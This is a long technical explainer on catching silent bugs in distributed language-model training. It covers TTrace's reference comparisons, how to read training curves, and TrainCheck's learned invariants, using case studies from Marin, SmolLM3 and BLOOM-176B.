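A relative error of 0.01 could be harmless or a sign of a bug, depending on the number format and where in the model it occurs. Many training programs use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. This gap of about 0.0078, called machine epsilon (ε), indicates the size of the relative errors that rounding can cause. A distributed program performs some operations in a different order from the reference, so it rounds differently and passes slightly different values to later layers.

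A simple model shows how the errors build up. Suppose each layer adds new rounding error of at most c × ε, where c is a constant, and multiplies the error it receives by at most C. If the values themselves stay about the same size from layer to layer, then:

error after layer l ≤ C × error after layer l − 1 + c × ε

If C is 1, each layer adds the same amount to the limit, so the error after L layers is at most L × c × ε. The limit rises steeply as C increases. After 128 layers, it is 128 × c × ε if C is 1, about 257 × c × ε if C is 1.01, and about 2 million × c × ε if C is 1.1.

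*TTrace* gives a mathematical argument that C is close to 1 for a newly initialized transformer, the type of network used in most language models. With standard random weights, C is very likely at most 1 plus a term proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The argument assumes disturbances are small and random, and that both programs calculate each layer accurately enough. Under these assumptions, the expected relative error after L layers is roughly proportional to L × ε.

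The factor is only roughly 1, and even a small excess over 1 compounds across layers. If d is 4,096, √d is 64, and the proportional formula becomes less reliable once a model has many more than 64 layers. For the gradients, we must also assume that the backward pass doesn't greatly amplify errors. The gradients' error can then grow by a factor close to 1 at each layer on the way back, so the earliest layers should have the largest errors.

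TTrace sets a separate threshold for each tensor by measuring the effect of a small disturbance, rather than relying on these formulas. It runs the reference twice, once with the original input and once with the input randomly changed by about machine epsilon. The difference between the two runs shows how much each part of the model amplifies a disturbance the size of a rounding error.

Suppose the change in input alters layer 1's output by 1% and layer 30's by 3%. If the distributed program differs from the reference by 2.8% at layer 30, rounding is enough to explain it. The same difference at layer 1 would be suspicious. A fixed limit of 0.0078 (0.78%) would raise false alarms throughout the model.

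In experiments with up to 128 layers, rounding errors grew gradually and stayed within a small multiple of machine epsilon. Llama, a family of language models, and Mamba, a network with a different design, behaved similarly. The method also worked in a test with an 8-bit format, partly because that program still stored its intermediate results in BF16. The two bugs that the paper examines most closely produced errors around 100 times machine epsilon, which were easy to distinguish from rounding errors. A correct program with tensor parallelism stayed near the expected level, but one comparison isn't enough to establish how often the method would raise a false alarm.

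### The bugs TTrace found and how it located them

The researchers tested TTrace on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large models on many GPUs, and TransformerEngine, an NVIDIA library that speeds up transformer calculations. They recreated 11 known silent bugs using old versions of the code, and TTrace detected all of them. They then tried many combinations of parallel training methods in the latest stable releases and found three new bugs. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time the paper appeared. The new bugs are stronger evidence of the method's value because people had already noticed and reported the known ones.

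Eight of the 14 bugs were wrong calculations, and six were wrong or missing communication between GPUs. The table gives some examples. Context parallelism divides a long sequence of tokens among GPUs. Sequence parallelism also divides the sequence, but in layers that tensor parallelism does not split, such as LayerNorm.

| Status | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Data parallelism scales the loss incorrectly | Wrong gradients |
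| Known | ZeRO fails to update the weights | The affected weights do not learn |
| Known | Pipeline parallelism divides the layers incorrectly | The program trains the wrong model |
| New | Sequence parallelism does not synchronize LayerNorm weights | Wrong gradients |
| New | Context parallelism calculates attention gradients incorrectly | Wrong gradients |
| New | Tensor and context parallelism together give wrong LayerNorm gradients | Wrong gradients |

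The test for changed weights could reveal the ZeRO fault, but incorrectly scaled gradients are harder to notice. AdamW divides the average gradient by a measure of its usual size, so doubling every gradient doubles both quantities and leaves the update almost the same. The loss curve may look normal, although the program may clip gradients that it should have left alone. TTrace would report a relative error of 1 for the doubled gradients.

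A wrong value doesn't immediately reveal its cause, because an error in one layer carries into every later layer. The bug that took 4,000 iterations to change the loss by 3% was in the embedding layer. With the embedding table split among four GPUs, the row for token 40,000 should be on the second GPU. That GPU supplies the row, the others supply zeros, and the program adds the four results. Each GPU uses a mask to ignore tokens whose rows are on other GPUs. In the faulty program the mask was wrong, so the lookup returned wrong values for some tokens.

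The error was largest in the first few layers and shrank as it passed through later ones, which may help explain why the loss changed so little. Values throughout the model still differed from the reference. To find the source, TTrace runs both programs again and replaces the input to every part of the model with newly generated values that are the same in both. A part that works correctly then gives the right output even if an earlier part is broken. In this example, only the embedding layer's output would still differ from the reference. The replacement also removes rounding error from earlier layers, which makes small faults easier to find.

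### Faults that the comparison cannot detect

If both programs contain the same mistake, as can easily happen when they share code, their results will still agree. For example, a wrong loss function copied into both programs would pass the test. Checking the initial loss might reveal the mistake, because that test compares the loss with a mathematically derived value instead of another program's result.

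Giving both programs the same weights also hides errors in how the distributed program creates its initial weights. TTrace would probably have missed the random-seed bug in SmolLM3's first run, because the layers calculated correctly with the weights they had. Hugging Face's slower comparison could reveal the bug because each program initialized its own weights.

The same limitation applies to data, because TTrace bypasses the data loader when it supplies the input. It can't find forbidden documents, incorrect proportions of different sources, or a loader that fills a batch with text from one file. The clauses that cover these problems need their own tests and records.

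The reference usually has to fit on one GPU, so teams often test a smaller version of the model. Some bugs appear only at full size. For example, a matrix with 100,000 rows and 50,000 columns has 5 billion entries, but a 32-bit signed integer can hold values only up to about 2.1 billion. Code that uses such an integer to locate entries could work on the small model and fail on the large one. A test on eight GPUs can also miss faults that appear only with hundreds of ranks or silent data corruption on a chip that wasn't part of the test.

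*TTrace* suggests two ways to use a larger reference. The team can move some of the data or calculations to the computer's main processor and memory, though this makes the run slower. Alternatively, the team can run the reference with a few parallel methods it has already tested, such as pipeline parallelism, and use it to check the remaining methods. Both options add code that could contain mistakes.

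A test of one iteration also leaves out later events, such as restarting after a crash or switching to a new data mixture. The team could repeat the comparison from a later checkpoint, but the argument about rounding covers newly initialized layers, so the team would need to measure the thresholds again with the trained weights.

The effect of some faults is too small to detect in one step. For example, a program might wrongly apply a weight decay of 0.1 to the embeddings at a learning rate of 0.0002. Each step would shrink them by 0.002%, far less than the rounding error in BF16. Over 50,000 steps, the decay alone would reduce them to about 37% of their original size. A clause on weight decay can catch this if the program logs the values that the optimizer uses.

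A successful test applies only to the configuration tested, because a different parallel layout or software version may run untested code. The team should store the code version, library versions and parallel settings with the test results, and have the training program log the same information at launch and after every restart. If the logged information differs from the stored information, the team should repeat the test.

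## Reading loss, gradient and throughput curves during the run

Tests before launch cover a few steps of one configuration, but a full run has millions of steps and may restart many times, so teams watch summary curves while the model trains. A departure from the specification is visible on a curve only if it moves the curve by more than its usual variation and someone knows where the curve should have been.

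| Curve | What it measures | Departures that tend to move it | Departures that can leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Average −ln p on the current batch | A large change in the data, updates that fail | A few forbidden documents |
| Validation loss | Average −ln p on fixed text kept out of training | Faults that make the whole model worse | Wrong data unrelated to the fixed text |
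| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient over all weights | Losses added instead of averaged, a smaller batch, corrupted values | A small share of wrong data |
| Weight norm | Size of the weights, in total or by layer | Wrong weight decay or learning rate | Wrong documents of a similar kind |
| Activation statistics | Typical size of a layer's outputs, or the share that are zero | A missing normalization layer, badly scaled starting weights | Wrong token totals |
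| Throughput | Tokens processed per second | Slow storage, a model of the wrong size | Wrong documents, wrong learning rate |
| Checkpoint evaluations | Test scores of saved checkpoints | Faults that slow learning | Forbidden data on subjects the tests don't cover |

### Training loss and validation loss

The training loss depends on both the model and the text in the batch. The validation loss uses the same text every time, so it changes only when the model changes. If the training loss shifts and the validation loss doesn't, the likely cause is a change in the training data.

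Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, had such a case with a model of 32 billion weights. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the validation losses didn't react. Marin would normally expect this after a change in the data mixture, but nobody had changed it. The team suspected the shuffle. To save memory, the program calculated the order of the data from a formula instead of storing a shuffled list:

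position in the dataset = (a × x + b) mod N

Here x counts the items read so far, N is the number of items, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If N is 11, a is 2 and b is 0, the program reads items 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. It reads every item exactly once, so a check of document identities would pass. But if the items are sorted by topic, the model goes through all the topics in order twice.

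Marin restarted from step 160,000 with a formula that shuffles the data more thoroughly. The shift didn't return, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) credits the new shuffle. The second attempt also used different mathematics data, so it didn't test the shuffle alone. Whether the first attempt broke its specification depends on how the specification was worded. The program followed its formula, but the attempt would have failed a clause that required each batch to resemble a random sample.

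The scatter of the training loss can also reveal that a program is using less of each batch than specified. Suppose the loss varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the program drops half of each batch, the average loss hardly changes at first, but the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, to about 0.028. Two hundred independent steps are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 5%, so this rise would be clear.

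Smaller changes in batch size are harder to detect from the scatter, though a log of the batch size would show them within one step. Marin reduced its batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 at step 18,500, when it had three groups of processors instead of four, and changed it back at step 21,010. The reduction should have increased the scatter by only 3%. Even if the normal scatter were known exactly, detecting that increase at three standard errors would take about 4,200 steps, and the smaller batch lasted only 2,510.

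### Gradients, weights and activations

The gradient norm often rises before the loss does. In Marin's run it was usually about 0.2, and loss spikes tended to follow steps with much larger values. The clipping limit was 1.0, so clipping left most steps unchanged. The team lowered the limit to 0.2 at about step 56,400. The team also found that the update norm, the size of the optimizer's change to the weights, jumped before the gradient norm did.

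At step 72,233 the team added a filter that cut back unusually large updates, but they accidentally switched it off for a few thousand steps between about 74,000 and 80,000. This was a departure from the intended setup. Training became less stable during that period, and Marin thinks the missing filter may have contributed. The curves can't confirm this because the spikes had started long before, but a record of whether the filter was on would have revealed the mistake immediately.

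A planned change can also make the loss jump suddenly. At step 80,000 Marin added QK-Norm, which rescales values inside the attention layers. The loss jumped, then recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes stopped. Someone without a list of planned changes might have mistaken this jump for a fault.

Hardware faults can produce similar patterns. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes experiments that injected wrong values into the calculation. In one example, the update norm spiked, and the loss rose briefly before settling slightly above its earlier path. The gradient norm also jumped in these experiments, but the paper uses it only as supporting evidence because a jump doesn't prove that the update did harm.

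They also found that an infinite gradient norm becomes zero after clipping, because the program multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the norm, which is zero when the norm is infinite. If the log holds only the clipped norm, a reader could miss a serious fault, so the program should record the norm both before and after clipping.

The weight norm changes slowly, which makes it useful for finding faults that are too small to see in one step. The program from the previous section wrongly applies weight decay to the embeddings, and decay alone shrinks them to 37% of their size over 50,000 steps. If the embeddings start with a norm of 30 and the other weights have a norm of 100, the total norm falls only from 104.4 to 100.6, while the embeddings' own norm falls from 30 to 11. Logging each layer's norm separately adds almost no overhead and makes this fault obvious.

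Activation statistics describe the values that a layer passes on. If a layer should set about half of its outputs to zero and the log shows 99%, most of that layer has stopped contributing. The cause could be badly scaled starting weights or a learning rate that is too high, so the statistic is more useful for locating the problem than for finding its cause.

### Throughput and checkpoint evaluations

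Throughput mainly shows whether the machines and the data supply work as planned. Throughput fell steeply within hours of SmolLM3's first launch. Hugging Face matched the biggest fall to delays in reading from disk. The dataset took up 24 terabytes, and the shared storage system had started moving parts of it to slower storage during training. The team copied the data to each machine's own drives, but sharp drops continued.

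The engineers then reproduced the throughput drops on every single machine they tried, which ruled out a faulty component. Shortening the planned run from 3.2 million steps to 32,000 made the drops smaller. This pointed to the data loader, which was building an index that grew with the number of steps. The slow loader wasted time but did not change what the model learned. Its replacement restored the speed but introduced the ordering fault that made the loss noisy, so a normal throughput curve did not show that the data was being loaded correctly.

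Checkpoint evaluations measure abilities that the loss may not track closely, but they are noisy. If a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real difference. The random seed adds more variation. Hugging Face found that HELMET, a long-text benchmark, gave noticeably different results for the same training with different seeds, and chose another test.

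Training on forbidden test questions can lower a benchmark score as well as raise it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists such contamination among the faults that leave the loss and benchmark scores looking healthy, and describes the same problem for rewards in reinforcement learning. In Marin's run, however, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though its training data contained the test questions. The evaluation used a different format from the training data, with calculation tags to which the model had learned to assign low probability. Marin believes this made the model perform much worse. With another prompt format, the result looked reasonable.

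The settings would not have revealed this, because Marin had updated its preparation code to leave out the test file, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the old dataset. After the team replaced the mathematics data, the score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. OLMo 2 32B, a comparable open model, scored 76.4, and Marin notes that its own weak mathematics results may have other causes.

### Predicting the final result from early measurements

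Several of these signals together can predict how well a model will turn out. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) analyzed 23,788 small training runs. They trained three kinds of image classifier on the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST datasets for up to 15 epochs, or passes through the training data, and varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalization.

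They recorded the loss and training accuracy at every epoch, along with two internal signals. The first was the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. For each of up to 200,000 sampled weights, the program divided the size of the average gradient by the standard deviation across mini-batches, then averaged the results. A weight whose gradient averages 0.002 and has a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 0.2. The other signal was the growth of the weight norm:

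growth = (norm now − starting norm) / starting norm

The researchers also measured once, early in each run, what share of the activations just before the output layer were zero or negative. They gave all this information and the four settings to a statistical model, which predicted the final test accuracy. They measured its success with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors / sum of squared differences from the mean)

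Always guessing the mean gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. With five epochs of measurements, R² was between 0.92 and 0.99 on settings held out for the final test. For ResNet-18, the largest network, on CIFAR-10, the average error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 26.9 for guessing the mean. With only one epoch of measurements, R² was still between 0.84 and 0.97.

Most of this information was in the loss and accuracy curves and the settings. Adding the gradient and weight signals to the curves raised R² by 0.060 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.0046 for the simplest network on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNet-18, these signals reduced the average error by 2.6 points. Adding the four settings to the curves instead reduced it by about 3.5 points, from 7.5 to 4.0. The activation measurement was among the least useful inputs.

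These results may not carry over to large language models. Five epochs were a third of each full run, and the networks and datasets were small. The researchers also chose many settings close to the boundary between success and failure, so the error rates aren't representative of ordinary runs. Some settings in the final test were probably close to those used to build the predictor, which may have made prediction easier. The predictor for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 missed 19 of 289 failures, mostly runs that looked moderately good for five epochs and then stalled or collapsed.

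Naik and colleagues predicted outcomes but didn't test whether the curves could expose a setting that differed from the one requested. If a program uses twice the specified weight decay and the model still learns well, a correct prediction of high accuracy wouldn't reveal the discrepancy. The researchers also found 200 runs that appeared in two overlapping data exports, and 160 of them had different measurements in each. They attribute this to ordinary variation in GPU calculations, so we shouldn't expect even a correct run to match another run's curve exactly.

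### Where an expected curve comes from

An earlier run can supply the expected curve if the two runs are similar enough. Marin compared its 32-billion-weight model with its earlier 8-billion-weight model and was somewhat reassured that the new one was doing far better for the same amount of computation. As Marin notes, however, the data were different and the new batches were about three to eight times as large. The comparison showed no sign of the instability that later forced Marin to change the architecture.

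A more exact method is to predict the curve from smaller models. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, divided the loss at each point by the final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.3 after 60% of its training and ends at 3.0. The ratio at that point is 1.1, so a larger model that will end at 2.5 should have a loss of about 2.75 after 60% of its own training.

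For models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights, these rescaled curves nearly coincided. The models had to share the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per weight and the same value of τ:

τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

The batch size is in tokens. τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. In the invented 3-billion-parameter run, τ is 2 million / (0.0002 × 0.1 × 10 trillion) = 0.01, so the average covers about 50,000 of the 5 million steps.

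A wrong batch size, learning rate or weight decay changes τ and therefore the shape of the curve, but two mistakes can cancel. If a program doubled both the batch size and the learning rate, τ would stay the same and the rescaled curve would probably look much as expected. Checking the clauses on individual settings would still reveal both mistakes.

The method helped engineers find a fault in a training run with 1.8 billion weights. The smoothed loss began to rise only after 90% of training, but a comparison with a 500-million-weight model showed that the curves had separated at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different set of machines. The team repeated the training with various batch sizes and found a numerical fault in the code that calculated the loss. The fault appeared only when the program processed certain numbers of sequences at a time. After the team fixed it and restarted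 from before the separation, the run followed the expected curve. If the engineers had relied on the later rise in the loss, they might have looked for repeated text late in the dataset.

Other researchers have found the same regularity. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, among small models, the curves for different model sizes differed no more than the curves for different random seeds. Slightly wrong settings visibly disturbed the match. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar match for image-generating models after the first 15% of training.

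Nobody knows the final loss during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues estimated it by choosing the value that best aligned the new curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. This makes the method worse at detecting faults present from the start. If a bug makes the loss 2% too high at every step, the estimated final loss is also 2% too high, and dividing by it removes the difference. Estimating the final loss from smaller runs instead would keep the difference visible, unless those runs have the same bug.

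The training loss can also deviate from its expected curve when the validation loss does not. Late in training, some of their larger models improved more than expected on the training data but not on held-out text. The training and validation losses therefore need separate expected values.

A team can also publish a single expected loss before training starts. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reports that Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights. According to the summary published with his post, the finished run reached a lower loss. To serve as a test, such a prediction also needs upper and lower limits, because an unexpectedly low loss could come from a cautious forecast or from test text in the training data.

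Teams without suitable runs of their own can compare against published logs, such as those Marin released with its 32-billion-weight model. Losses from models with different tokenizers aren't directly comparable, because a longer token is usually harder to predict. Dividing each loss by the average number of bytes per token removes much of this difference, though the losses still have to be measured on the same text. For example, a loss of 2.4 with four bytes per token and a loss of 3.0 with five both come to 0.6 per byte.

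### How Hugging Face found the seed bug in SmolLM3

The random-seed bug in SmolLM3's first full run affected the starting weights, so there was no earlier bug-free period to compare with. Hugging Face's engineers caught it at about 1 trillion tokens because they had kept checkpoints of SmolLM2, an older model with a similar training recipe. SmolLM3 should have been ahead of SmolLM2 because it had more weights and better data, but nobody could calculate by how much. If the bug had had a smaller effect, SmolLM3 might still have been slightly ahead, and the team might not have noticed the problem.

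The engineers had already tested the changes in architecture and data, which left the training software. Tensor parallelism was the most obvious untested difference, since SmolLM2 fitted on one GPU and SmolLM3 needed two. They hadn't tested it earlier because their small trial runs with 3 billion weights also used tensor parallelism, and the results had looked sensible. Those trials contained the same bug, so they were poor references for detecting it.

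The team then trained a smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, both with and without tensor parallelism, using SmolLM3's data and settings. The version with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower test scores, and comparing the two versions' weights led the team to the shared seed.

The team fixed the problem by adding each rank's number to the seed. When it repeated the comparison, the losses and test scores of the two versions matched. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, because the team changed the suspected cause and the gap disappeared. The team also trained two more models with 3 billion weights each, one with SmolLM2's recipe and one with SmolLM3's. SmolLM3's recipe did better, and both models beat the original SmolLM2, as the team had expected.

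Hugging Face found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. The restart discarded about 1 trillion tokens of training, out of a planned 11 trillion. Hugging Face judged that continuing the original run would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost.

### How small a change the average loss can reveal

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in the invented run come from the wrong source, and that the model's loss on them is 0.5 higher than on the tokens they replaced. The average loss then rises by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the loss varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over n independent steps has a standard error of 0.02/√n. For the shift to equal three standard errors:

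0.005 = 3 × 0.02/√n

√n = 12, so n = 144

The invented run completes 144 steps in about 32 seconds. Neighboring steps may not be independent, for example because the data loader reads related documents together, and the check would then need more of them. But the calculation also assumes that the checker knows exactly what the loss should be. If the expected loss is itself uncertain by 0.01, the total uncertainty is:

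√(0.01² + 0.02²/n)

The uncertainty never falls below 0.01, which is twice the shift, however many steps the checker averages. The shift would have to be at least 0.03 to reach three times the uncertainty. That would mean taking 6% of all tokens, or 600 billion, from the wrong source.

A wrong data source that enters partway through the run is easier to detect, because the run's own earlier loss can serve as the baseline. The average losses before and after the change are then both noisy, so the checker needs 288 independent steps on each side. The learning rate and the rest of the data have to stay the same across those steps. This comparison isn't possible if the wrong source is there from the first step.

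Recording the loss separately for each source helps in both cases. Suppose the wrong documents replace a third of the mathematics, which makes up 3% of the tokens. The average loss on tokens labeled as mathematics rises by about 0.17. The scatter is also larger, about 0.12 per step, because this average covers fewer tokens. Even so, the rise reaches three standard errors within five steps, and an uncertainty of 0.01 in the expected value no longer matters much.

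*Linger and Lose* (2026) gives an example of an average hiding a large local change. The researchers trained small models whose weights were limited to three values on facts about people. Late in training, the models lost much of what they had stored, but the average training loss rose by only 0.14 to 0.19. In one run, the loss on predicting names rose from 16 to 70, while the results for birth cities and universities stayed steady. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about evaluations, where a smooth overall trend can hide differences between kinds of text.

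Separate loss curves for each source can reveal the wrong text only if it is easier or harder to predict than the right text. If forbidden customer emails are similar enough to approved ones to have the same loss, they change neither the overall average nor their source's average, and only a record of which documents were used can reveal them.

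## Checking rules inside the run while it trains

A fault in the training software can leave every summary curve looking normal. This happened in 2022 with BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. For part of the run, copies of the LayerNorm weights that should have stayed equal were drifting apart. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the run took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs and was "surprisingly smooth".

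A program that checked whether the copies matched during training could have caught this within a few steps. In their paper on silent errors, Jiang and colleagues present TrainCheck, a tool that learns such rules from other training programs and checks them while a model trains.

### How copied weights drifted apart in BLOOM-176B

BLOOM's engineers split the attention layers among GPUs and kept a full copy of the LayerNorm weights on each one. They updated the weights with BF16Optimizer, a last-minute addition to the DeepSpeed training library. BF16Optimizer clipped the gradient for the copied layers only on the first GPU, so the copies received different gradients whenever the gradient norm exceeded the clipping limit.

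This drift can begin slowly. Suppose a LayerNorm weight has a gradient of 0.01 at each of the first two steps, and clipping should divide the gradient by four at step 1 and leave it unchanged at step 2. The first GPU then uses 0.0025 and 0.01, while the others use 0.01 both times. Because of AdamW's scaling, the first update is nearly the same on every GPU. At step 2, with common settings for the two running averages (0.9 and 0.95), the first GPU's update is only 87% as large as the others'. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the copies of the weight then differ by about 0.0000125.

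A check's result can depend on which version of the weights it reads. The optimizer updates weights in a 32-bit format, then rounds them to BF16, a 16-bit format, for the forward and backward passes. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1, and the next lower number in BF16 is about 0.996. At this learning rate, the 16-bit copies would all still be exactly 1 for roughly the first 20 steps, although the 32-bit weights already differed after two steps.

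Loss and accuracy stayed normal, probably because the split layers on each GPU adapted to that GPU's own LayerNorm weights. The damage appears when someone merges the pieces into a single model, which needs one set of LayerNorm weights. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and found that merging raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000.

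The fault went undetected for 10 days, and the developers found it only because they were investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues report that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days, and that merging the weights and limiting the damage took 9 additional days. These periods may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

The evidence was probably on disk the whole time. Hugging Face saved a checkpoint about every three hours, or around 80 in ten days, and the separate pieces still contained the conflicting copies, but no one had a reason to compare them. The code was also hard to get right. Jiang and colleagues trace the fault to DeepSpeed's change *bf16+pipeline parallelism (#1801)*, whose commit message lists several corrections to gradient clipping and to the calculation of the gradient norm.

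### Where silent errors begin

The error in BLOOM's training is one of 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied before designing TrainCheck. They took 70 from GitHub issues, 16 from discussion forums and 2 from industrial reports. No single component, such as user code or the training framework, caused more than 32% of the errors, so a tool that tests only one component would miss at least two-thirds of them.

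The mistakes were just as varied. Jiang and colleagues list misused functions, wrong assumptions, badly handled edge cases, timing problems between parallel processes and several other types. One user's program enlarged images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224. The 21-fold increase in pixels made training much slower, but the loss and accuracy kept changing as they normally would. In another case, a compiler kept using outdated code after an iteration without a backward pass, and the model stopped learning.

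Many of these errors began early in the run and took a long time to affect the loss, so Jiang and colleagues looked for rules about what happens inside each step. A rule can be exact if it describes something that the randomness in training doesn't affect, although they first expected to need probabilistic rules. For example, two copies of a weight should be equal at step 1,000 regardless of the loss, which is hard to predict.

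TrainCheck learns these rules from programs that people already trust, such as a library's official examples. This works because very different training programs call the same library functions and should use them in the same way. People could also write the rules by hand, but training software changes quickly and the exact conditions are easy to get wrong.

### How TrainCheck learns its rules

TrainCheck first runs the trusted programs and records a trace of each. Each trace contains function calls with their inputs and results, changes to the model and optimizer, and the context of each record, such as the step and the rank.

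It then looks for patterns of five kinds:

| Relation | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two values are equal, even as they change | Copies of a weight match |
| EventContain | One event happens during another | The optimizer's step changes the weights |
| APISequence | Certain calls all happen, in a fixed order | The program clears old gradients before computing new ones |
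| APIArg | An input is the same in all calls, or different in each | Each data-loading worker gets its own random seed |
| APIOutput | A result meets a constraint | A function that prepares a batch returns as many items as it received |

A rule of the fourth kind might have caught the shared seed in SmolLM3's first run, if the trusted programs had given every tensor-parallel rank a different seed.

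TrainCheck searches the trace for cases where each relation might apply. For example, if two weights have the same value at some point, the tool forms the hypothesis that weights are equal. The hypothesis covers all weights as a type, because testing every pair separately would take too long. Even the small model used for the BLOOM example had 104 weight tensors, which form 5,356 pairs.

The hypothesis "all weights are equal" is false as it stands, since the trace had 38 unequal pairs for every equal pair. Many tools that learn rules from examples would discard a hypothesis with so many exceptions. TrainCheck instead looks for a precondition that separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, and drops the hypothesis if it can't find one.

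A precondition combines simple conditions about the records being compared. Each condition can require a property to be present in all the records, have the same value in all of them, have one particular value, or differ between them. The precondition is safe if it's true for every pair that satisfies the rule and false for every pair that doesn't.

### Deriving the rule that BLOOM broke

The next table extends a simplified example from Jiang and colleagues. It shows four pairs of weights recorded in a healthy run with two tensor-parallel ranks.

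| Pair of weights | Marked as split | On a GPU | Same layer and step | Different ranks | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm in layer 3, ranks 0 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Attention in layer 3, ranks 0 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| LayerNorm in layers 3 and 4, both on rank 0 | No | Yes | No | No | **No** |
| LayerNorm in layer 3 on rank 0 and layer 4 on rank 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | **No** |

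TrainCheck starts with everything that is true of the equal pair: neither weight is marked as split, both are on a GPU, they come from the same layer and step, and they are on different ranks. None of the unequal pairs meets all four conditions, so the combination is safe. The tool then removes conditions that don't help to tell the pairs apart. All four pairs are on a GPU, so that condition goes. The remaining rule is:

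*If two weights come from the same layer and step, are on different tensor-parallel ranks, and are not marked as split, they must be equal.*

If the run also uses data parallelism, several groups of GPUs hold the same pieces of the split layers. Some split weights are then equal too, so "not marked as split" no longer holds for every equal pair. TrainCheck divides the equal pairs into subgroups, finds the conditions for each and joins them with "or". Under the resulting rule, two copies of a weight must match if they are compared across data-parallel ranks, or if they are compared across tensor-parallel ranks and the weight isn't split.

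TrainCheck doesn't use one tensor's value as a condition for a rule about another, because some of these conditions would be safe but useless. For example, equal weights normally receive equal gradients, so the tool could have learned the rule "if the gradients are equal, the weights are equal." In BLOOM the clipped gradients differed, so this rule would have skipped the weights that were drifting.

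Jiang and colleagues learned the rule from an official example that trains a GPT language model on only two GPUs. The example used a different optimizer and number format from BLOOM. Rules about the optimizer's function calls didn't carry over to BLOOM, because the two optimizers handle clipping differently, but the rule about weights did. When the researchers reproduced the bug, clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third.

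The report also helped locate the fault. Copies matched across data-parallel ranks but not across tensor-parallel ranks, where the rule applied only to LayerNorm weights. This suggested that the fault was in how the optimizer handled LayerNorm.

### Checking the rules during a real run

TrainCheck records function calls by replacing the relevant Python functions with versions that write to the trace and then call the original. It also wraps the model and optimizer in an object that records changes to them. Python's built-in tracing of every function call made training 200 to 550 times slower.

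The tool stores a hash of each tensor instead of its values, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.00000001 in a single number. It can check rules about copied weights by reading the model's state at intervals, but it has to record every change immediately to check rules about what happens during a function call.

Six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules, many of them redundant or about functions that rarely go wrong. Jiang and colleagues reduced these to 100, giving priority to functions that are important, less tested or likely to change. During training, the tool tests a rule's precondition and then the rule itself whenever it has enough information to do so.

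Checking 100 randomly chosen rules typically added less than 2% to the training time. In the worst case a step took 1.6 times as long, but this was in a toy model with steps so short that even a little recording slowed them noticeably. At 2%, the invented 13-day run from earlier sections would take about six hours longer. Jiang and colleagues measured these slowdowns on single servers with at most eight GPUs, so the slowdown from collecting records from hundreds of ranks could be different.

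Learning the rules can take much longer than checking them. Learning time grew roughly with the square of the amount of trace data and reached 38 hours in the largest test, which used about 540 megabytes of traces. A team only has to learn the rules once for a set of example programs, before its own run begins.

### Results on 20 reproduced errors

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors and tested TrainCheck on them. It detected 18, all within one iteration of the fault first taking effect. Its reports pointed to the exact cause in 10 of those cases and close to the cause in the other 8.

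They compared it with three detectors that monitor curves such as loss and accuracy. One looks for spikes, one looks for a lack of progress, and one uses general methods for finding unusual values. Together, the detectors found 2 of the 20 errors, both cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely. PyTea and NeuRI, research tools that check whether tensors have the right shapes, found 1. An alarm counted only if it didn't also appear in the corrected version of the program.

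One of the errors was in the function that prepared inputs for Pixtral, a model that processes images and text. The function returned only the first item of each batch, so a batch of 32 would have shrunk to 1 without an error message. TrainCheck had used a similar model's example program to derive the rule that the function should return as many items as it receives.

The comparison probably understates what people can learn from curves. The curve-based detectors used the same settings for all 20 errors and had no reference curve. Engineers who compared the loss with that of a good run might have found more of the errors.

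Jiang and colleagues also chose the errors and ran all the tests themselves. Six of the 20 errors, including the BLOOM one, came from the study they had used to design the tool. The 20 weren't a random sample of silent errors, since every one had a known cause and was reproducible. Even if they had been, detecting 18 of them would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

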